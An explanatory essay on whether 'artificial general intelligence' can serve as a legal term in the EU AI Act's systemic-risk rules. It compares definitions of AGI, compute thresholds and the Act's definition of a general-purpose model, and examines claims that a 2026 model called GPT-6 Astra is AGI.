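# Artificial general intelligence as a legal term, and whether it belongs in the regulation of systemic-risk AI models

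## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies dispute the exact definition, and some avoid the term. Even so, the European Union and some US states now have laws for the most capable AI models. The best known, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*.

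People often discuss the systemic-risk rules as if they were rules on AGI. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, explained in *General-purpose AI*, its fact sheet on the Act, that the EU had provided for systemic risk "in anticipation of possible artificial general intelligence". But *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, an article from the Law Society of Ireland, the professional body for solicitors, warned that the Act as written might not foresee AGI at all.

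The Act attaches no duty to AGI. In Recital 12, the drafters base the meaning of "AI system" on whether a system can infer outputs such as predictions or decisions, without comparing it with people. The systemic-risk rules use the term "high-impact capabilities". Under the Act's definition, a model has these if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models, so the comparison is with other models. Callaghan Innovation wrongly stated in its fact sheet that the Act leaves this term undefined, so the fact sheet is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

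Still, the association with AGI has a basis. The Brussels Times listed "loss of control" among the systemic risks, alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Losing control is also the classic worry about AGI. Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* that in August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it one of the most serious security risks and pointed to the AI Act as part of the answer. The law and the AGI debate therefore cover much of the same subject matter in different words. Whether the law should adopt the term "AGI" depends on what the term means and on what a legal term has to do.

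### Three senses of "general"

"General-purpose AI model" and "artificial general intelligence" share the word "general", which causes much of the confusion. The word has at least three senses here.

Something can be general because people can use it for many purposes. A speech-recognition model is general in this sense because companies can build it into dictation software, subtitles, call centres and court records, although it only turns sound into text. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, compares the shift from narrow to general AI with the difference between a calculator and a general-purpose computer. The maker of a general-purpose computer, unlike the maker of a calculator, does not know what customers will do with it. Lawmakers who regulate AI use by use have the same problem, which is why this sense of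 "general" matters to them.

A model can also be general because it performs many different tasks competently. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was general in this sense because it could translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any topic. But it was far from matching humans across all tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that it struggled to produce rhymes or multiply three-digit numbers.

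The term "AGI" has the human-level sense, which requires performance equal to a person's across most cognitive tasks. Applying it therefore requires a human comparator, the person or group against which the system is measured. A system that could do any desk job as well as an average employee, and no better, would be AGI but not artificial superintelligence, the term for AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

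All three senses concern breadth, which is separate from skill. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but is not general in any of the three senses.

The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model draws on the many-uses and many-tasks senses and doesn't mention human-level ability. Negele and colleagues write in a footnote that the EU terms set "a much lower bar" than definitions of AGI, and that a model can qualify without being capable of economically valuable labour. The second claim is probably too strong, since a model that competently translates and summarises is doing work that people are paid to do. But they are right about the bar, and their warning, in a paper with AGI in its title, suggests that readers could easily confuse the two terms.

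Even the lower bar, "significant generality", is hard to locate because the Act's articles do not define the phrase. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a rough guide. A model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, without labels that people supply. This leaves open how varied the model's tasks must be, which matters for a model like ESM3. It performs many tasks, but all of them involve the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it qualifies. Recital 98 leaves room for that argument, but much of the argument relies on the model's danger. The code of practice that accompanies the Act puts biological risk near the centre of systemic risk,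 yet the Act can treat a model as a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. If generality means breadth across human language and knowledge, a hazardous biology model could fall outside the systemic-risk rules. Even someone who doubts that ESM3 is "general" in any ordinary sense can accept that a model with a narrow range of tasks may still be dangerous.

### Models, systems and training compute

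The EU rules apply to models, whereas most definitions of AGI describe systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as an architecture and its trained parameters, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. GPT-4o, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. In guidance quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission similarly treats AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

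The line between an AI model and an AI system can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components around the model had elicited the behaviour. The same researchers collected definitions from regulations, standards and academic papers, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model" and related terms. The systemic-risk rules therefore rest on "AI model", the less developed of the two concepts. The AI Act's drafting history partly explains this. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts that most of the Act targets systems, and that the Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models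 until the Council and the Parliament added them.

The distinction matters for AGI because search tools, memory and the ability to run code can all make a system much more capable while the model inside it stays the same. A company could in principle bring a system past someone's threshold for AGI by improving the software around a model it trained a year earlier. A law based only on the model's properties would not take that improvement into account.

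What such laws mostly look at is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) Developers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

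Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). The rule of thumb suits networks that use every parameter to process every token. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the calculation includes only the active parameters.

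The formula doesn't account for what the tokens are about, so fifteen trillion tokens of chess games would give the same figure as fifteen trillion tokens from books and the web. Training compute measures how much calculation went into a model, and a law that uses it as a proxy for generality (an easily measured stand-in) relies on developers' habit of spending large budgets on broad data. Developers mostly do this, but nothing obliges them to, as protein models show.

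### What a legal definition has to do

Dictionary definitions can be loose at the edges. A legal definition decides whether someone has to file reports, submit to inspection or pay a fine. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, collected the demands that EU and US law place on such definitions and arrived at six:

- It must not be over-inclusive, that is, it must not catch cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose.
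- It must not be under-inclusive and leave out cases that the law ought to cover.
- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a particular case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, which means that it should follow ordinary language and that, at least in principle, people without expert knowledge can apply it.
- It should be practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only information that people typically have.
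- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress, and so should avoid elements that are likely to change soon.

These requirements differ in legal force. The rule against over-inclusion comes from the principle of proportionality, under which the EU may not go further than its objectives require. Precision and understandability come from the principle of legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the US. Under both, people must not have to guess what a statute requires. A court can strike down a law that breaches such principles. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice, so a law without them may be bad but still valid.

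Legal definitions often fail even for the plain term "AI". Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred legal and policy definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a sundial as AI. Definitions can also be too narrow. Schuett observes that if a law defines AI as a system that achieves its goals, it would not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure makes the car more dangerous.

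The criteria can also conflict. A compute threshold is very precise, since a model is either above or below it, but rather inflexible, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The term "AGI" is flexible because it names no technique that could go out of date, but this also makes it vague. Schuett doubted that anyone could define the generality of AGI well enough for law, and suggested that lawmakers instead define capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This may not solve the problem, because the definition also covers a spam filter that keeps learning from its users' corrections, which nobody wants to license as a step towards AGI.

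Schuett considers the objection that statutes are full of vague words and courts cope with them, and replies that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is extremely vague, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to "AGI", which has every difficulty of "AI" and adds a comparison with human beings. But the reply assumes that the term is there to decide who has duties, and words in and around a law also serve other purposes. Adams and colleagues hold that no single definition of AI is correct and that drafters should choose one according to context, and the term's purpose is part of that context.

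### Four jobs for one word

AGI can serve as a search or index keyword. Negele and colleagues list it among the keywords of their study, next to "European AI policy", even though they distinguish it from the EU's legal terms. This use is fine, and the six criteria hardly apply to it. A reader who searches for "AGI regulation" probably wants to find the AI Act, and a loose match wastes only a minute on the wrong document.

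AGI can be a stated reason for a rule. Officials may say, in a speech, a strategy paper or the opening recitals of a law, that they want powers over today's models because they expect AGI. For example, in a passage of the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) quoted by Negele and colleagues, the European Commission anticipated that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI. A reason can be fairly vague and still be good. Recitals have some legal effect, since courts consult them when an article is unclear, but a company does not break the law by falling under one.

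AGI becomes a trigger for a duty once a provision has the form "a provider of AGI shall notify the regulator". All six criteria then apply in full, because a company has to know on a particular day whether it has such a system, and a regulator has to be able to prove it. A label, which does not determine what a law covers, can easily be mistaken for a trigger. Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell", presumably there for communication. The annexes, with their lists of techniques and high-risk uses, determined what the draft covered. A statute could likewise have "AGI" in its title but use only a compute threshold to determine which systems it covers.

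Finally, a law can use AGI or superintelligence to name a prohibited class, as in "no person shall develop" such a system. The definition matters most here, because an overbroad ban makes ordinary products illegal, while an overbroad notification duty only creates unnecessary paperwork. A regulator can also test a finished model before deciding which duties apply to it, but a ban on development has to apply before the prohibited system exists, when there is nothing to test and the developer may not know what the training run will produce.

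## How researchers and companies define artificial general intelligence

A duty or ban that depends on AGI needs a definition of the term, and many exist. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions. It traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *Levels of AGI*, which Legg co-wrote, points out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Later definitions differ mostly in how they specify these.

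### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that systems can be measured against existing data, because economists already record what work people do and what it earns. The definition also doesn't depend on how a system works internally, which Morris and colleagues count as a strength.

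OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans an AGI must outperform. They could be the typical worker in each job or the best one. Morris and colleagues read the definition strictly, as requiring performance at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. If office work earns 60% of a country's wages but takes up 45% of its working hours, a system that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours. Taken literally, the definition also covers plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues infer from the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean to include physical work, but this is weak evidence because companies close divisions for many reasons.

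The amount of "economically valuable work" also changes as machines take it over. People earned a living by doing arithmetic until calculators made it almost free. If an AI system did a task for next to nothing, the price of that task would soon collapse, and the task would hardly count towards the total value of work at current prices. Anyone who wanted to apply the charter would therefore have to choose a base year for valuing work.

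Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value. The second objection seems weaker, because the charter requires only that a system outperform people, which a company could show in a trial before selling anything.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for any machine, however unlike a person. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

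Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. Chess against a particular opponent is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward stays within a limit.
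- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20 bits (1/1,048,576). Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher because it could learn a little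 in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires checking whether any shorter program also produces the description of the environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Researchers can therefore find a short program but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this as the main drawback and say that K can only be approximated.

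*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds two objections. First, the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although nearly all environments are above that. Second, the score depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter had argued that changing the reference computer adds at most a constant number of bits to K, and that the constant is small for any reasonable choice. But K is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

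As a definition of AGI, the formula has a more basic gap because it includes no comparison with humans and no threshold. Even an exact score would only rank agents, without establishing the level at which general intelligence begins.

### Chollet's efficient learner

François Chollet thinks it was a mistake to define intelligence without reference to humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. He doesn't measure skill directly because developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the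 task or by supplying endless practice.

Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks. For example, people navigate two-dimensional mazes easily and three-dimensional ones less well, but are effectively helpless in four dimensions. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and argues that we can meaningfully test generality only across the human range of tasks. In his view, a fair test should assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry.

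Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, on that principle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs its successors, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The definition does not list the skills. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes in a game. If it also counted training data, a language model would look much less efficient, because it has been trained on far more text than any person could read. Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account, so counting only actions simplifies it. The unfamiliar games are meant to compensate by limiting how much the training can help.

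### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold for artificial general intelligence. One axis is performance, with five levels above "No AI", and the other is generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
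| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues give a general system a particular level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a system can be brilliant at some tasks and still have a low rating. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for most earlier definitions. The system does not need to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills. It also does not need to have been released, because they want to measure what it could do rather than what it is already doing.

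Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, such as people literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. This makes Competent AGI (level 2) much broader than any human being, because nobody is as good as the median translator, the median tax lawyer and the median organic chemist, let alone at most other cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves out the word "skilled" when it uses AGI for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. The median human can't speak Hungarian or prepare a company's accounts, so a system could match that person on most tasks and still be well short of level 2.

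The grid also lacks a list of tasks and a pass mark. Morris and colleagues require "most" tasks in the main text, but suggest in a footnote that the proportion will be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that reached level 2 on 60% of tasks would therefore meet the requirement in the main text but not the one in the footnote. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose degrees of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains. This approach describes partial breadth better, but it still requires a list of domains.

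Google DeepMind has since begun such a list. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a team that again included Legg published a framework of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposed evaluating AI systems on all ten. Legg has now helped write a formula that does not refer to humans, a grid based on human percentiles, and a list of human faculties.

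### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

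| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

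The zero scores for long-term memory storage are the most interesting result. The tasks in that domain include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day and applying a format a team agreed on that week. Developers can get around the weakness by feeding the model a very long text each time or by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without fixing it. Discounting these workarounds is controversial, because people also rely on notebooks, and a company that buys an AI system may not care whether the memory is inside the model or in a separate database.

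The human standard is more demanding than it sounds, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the tests. Many actual graduates would presumably fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many, that their examples assume English, and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this last problem by comparing models under averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its result from 57% to zero.

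Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of the score. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract made AGI a condition, considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they respond that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They also distinguish AGI from dangerous AI, since in their view AI that can design a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before or after AGI.

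### Is the concept worth keeping?

Some researchers would rather stop trying to improve the definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term gives a false impression of agreement, because people who say they are working towards AGI may have quite different goals. They list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it processes, and whether it can handle tasks it did not see in training. Anyone who calls a system "general" without choosing among these leaves the choice for somebody to make later. The choice is not purely technical, because a definition based on economic value, like OpenAI's, involves a judgement about which human abilities matter.

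Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer that the field drop AGI as a goal rather than define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks that earlier writers had mixed together, and they concede that such work might avoid the problems they describe. But they give three reasons for dropping the goal. First, people want AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, but they think research needs many specific goals. Second, the term is so culturally prominent that it encourages hype even when researchers define it carefully. Third, if the field must have one overall goal, they think it should be to benefit people.

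The first and third reasons apply only to AGI as a research goal. Someone who wants to measure or regulate a system does not need the concept to unify anyone. The point about hype is harder to dismiss, because a careful definition has no effect on people who ignore it. Morris and colleagues keep the term because engineers and the public already use it. That seems a decent reason to define the term, but not a reason to trust claims that use it without a definition.

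More evidence may not end the disagreement either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, words that both describe and evaluate, so that people who agree on the facts still disagree about the word. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychology or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged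 under economic definitions without data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but the exercise shows that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete claim unless it specifies a definition.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 two prominent people made that kind of claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's newly released model, GPT-6 Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He also spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Huang had a product to promote, since OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Roytburg (2026)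 reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

The AGI Society, a research association, noted four days later in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replied that Marcus had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and was now arguing from a different list of ten tasks. The criticism has some force, because critics or makers who choose a test after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict they want.

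The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It had no direct evidence for some of them, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For those two, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The benchmark scores it collected varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. On three other benchmarks for AI agents, it scored between 41.4% and 59.3%.

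Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model produced the result, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several systems can do together.

The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This baseline is fairly tough because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

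Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Many news reports wrongly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol had used the standard harness, so the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, still a very large increase.

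Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on what is being tested. People playing these games remember their last move without writing it down, so the OpenAI harness arguably gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The gap also illustrates the difference between a model and a system, since the same model's score rose from about two-thirds to nearly 100% when the software around it changed.

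ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Walsh, one of the experts Information Age consulted, said that the benchmark measures only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

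The definitions give these verdicts on Astra:

| Definition | Human comparator | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Unskilled human | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Median skilled adult | Cannot be decided |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Highly proficient, well-educated adult | Not shown, and doubtful |
| ARC Prize | Any human skill, at human efficiency | Yes within ARC-AGI-3, undecided beyond it |
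| Legg and Hutter | None | Cannot be decided |

The clear "yes" is not worth much, since Morris and colleagues already gave ChatGPT the Emerging rating in 2023.

Brockman's own company defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is among the harder definitions to meet. In the scores that the AGI Society collected, Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark for AI agents. That gives little reason to think Astra meets the definition, but it does not rule Astra out, because the score does not compare it with paid workers, who might do worse on the same tasks.

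Astra would need full marks in every domain, including long-term memory storage, to qualify as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The ARC-AGI-3 results provide little evidence about long-term memory, because maintaining a train of thought during a game is closer to working memory than to remembering next week what a user said today.

Astra comes closest to meeting the definition based on learning efficiency, where the evidence has also changed most. In 2025, Aguilera Briones cited a best competition score of 24% on an ARC benchmark. Within a year, Astra was learning a newer set of games in fewer moves than most people need. But success at these neatly defined games does not show whether Astra can acquire "any skill a human can."

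Competent AGI is the hardest level to judge, and it matters most because it is closest to what people usually mean by AGI. Astra's mathematics is far above that level, but some of its work as an agent may be below it. Without a list of tasks and a pass mark, nobody can say whether Astra does enough tasks well enough to qualify. Forrester can therefore call Astra a barely competent AGI while others deny that it is AGI at all, and neither side can use the grid to prove the other wrong.

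## The European Union's definition of a general-purpose AI model

A company that releases a model in the EU must work out whether it is a "general-purpose AI model", but not whether it is AGI. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The systemic-risk class in Article 51 of the AI Act also depends on whether a model is general-purpose.

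### Article 3(63), element by element

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The article gives self-supervised training on a large amount of data only as an example, so a model trained another way can also qualify.

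The Act's articles do not define "significant generality", and it is unclear whether the phrase adds anything to "a wide range of distinct tasks". It might, for example, also require a model to cope with tasks that did not come up in training. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, in effect treats the two phrases as one requirement, which a model meets if it performs competently across enough domains. This is a sensible simplification, though a court might decide that each phrase has its own meaning.

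Article 3(63) sets no standard for "competently". A competent translation could be one that a professional would sign, one that an average bilingual person would produce, or one that is just about usable. Unlike most definitions of AGI, the article does not compare the model with humans. Lawmakers therefore avoid having to decide which humans to use, but anyone who tries to measure competence soon faces that decision. Burden and colleagues recommend a scale based on human success rates, because a raw benchmark score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Such a scale needs a reference population, and they acknowledge that human performance varies dramatically with education and expertise.

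What a model is "capable" of also depends on the software around it. Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers specify which tools a model may use during testing, since the Act does not.

The Act also does not explain how to count "distinct tasks". A model that only translates between any two of 100 languages performs 9,900 tasks if each direction counts separately, but only one if translation counts as a single task. Burden and colleagues note that "task" and "wide range" have to be defined together. They avoid counting tasks by instead testing four broad cognitive domains from a list of fourteen: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They think a general-purpose model does not need all fourteen, and they accept that someone else could defend a different four.

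The requirement that a model "can be integrated" into various systems probably excludes very little, since even a chess engine can go into a phone app, a website and a tournament broadcast. A developer could perhaps use cryptography to lock a capable model to a single device, as Burden and colleagues mention, but the Act doesn't make clear whether that would exclude the model from the definition.

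The research exception ends when a company places the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used a model only to speed up its own research would probably still be within the exception.

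### What recitals 97 to 99 add

Recital 97 says the definition should be based on "key functional characteristics", in particular generality and the ability to perform many tasks competently. Recital 98's rough guide of a billion parameters concerns how the model is built rather than what it can do. The recital presents the number of parameters as one indicator among others, so a smaller model is not automatically excluded. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

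A billion parameters is a low threshold. Burden and colleagues scored language models in their four domains, where a model's score is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. They then tested pass marks, mostly between 3 and 4.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
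| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

The one-billion-parameter model falls far below the lowest of these marks, although recital 98 suggests that a model of its size is significantly general. GPT-3.5 Turbo also falls short, though most people would surely call the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, to which it belongs, general-purpose. Burden and colleagues think a mark of 4.0 fits intuition well and should include GPT-4o, for example, but GPT-4o would narrowly miss it on these averages. The definition therefore covers either nearly every chatbot or only a handful, depending on how strictly one reads "competently", and neither Article 3(63) nor the recitals settle which reading is right.

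### The Commission's working test

The European Commission concluded in its July 2025 guidelines that it could not list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose. It adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- The developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model.
- The model can generate language (as text or audio), or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. It called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The test has a second part because compute does not measure the range of a model's abilities. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range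 of abilities. It accepts that image and video models can usually do less, but includes them because they can produce a wide variety of images and scenes.

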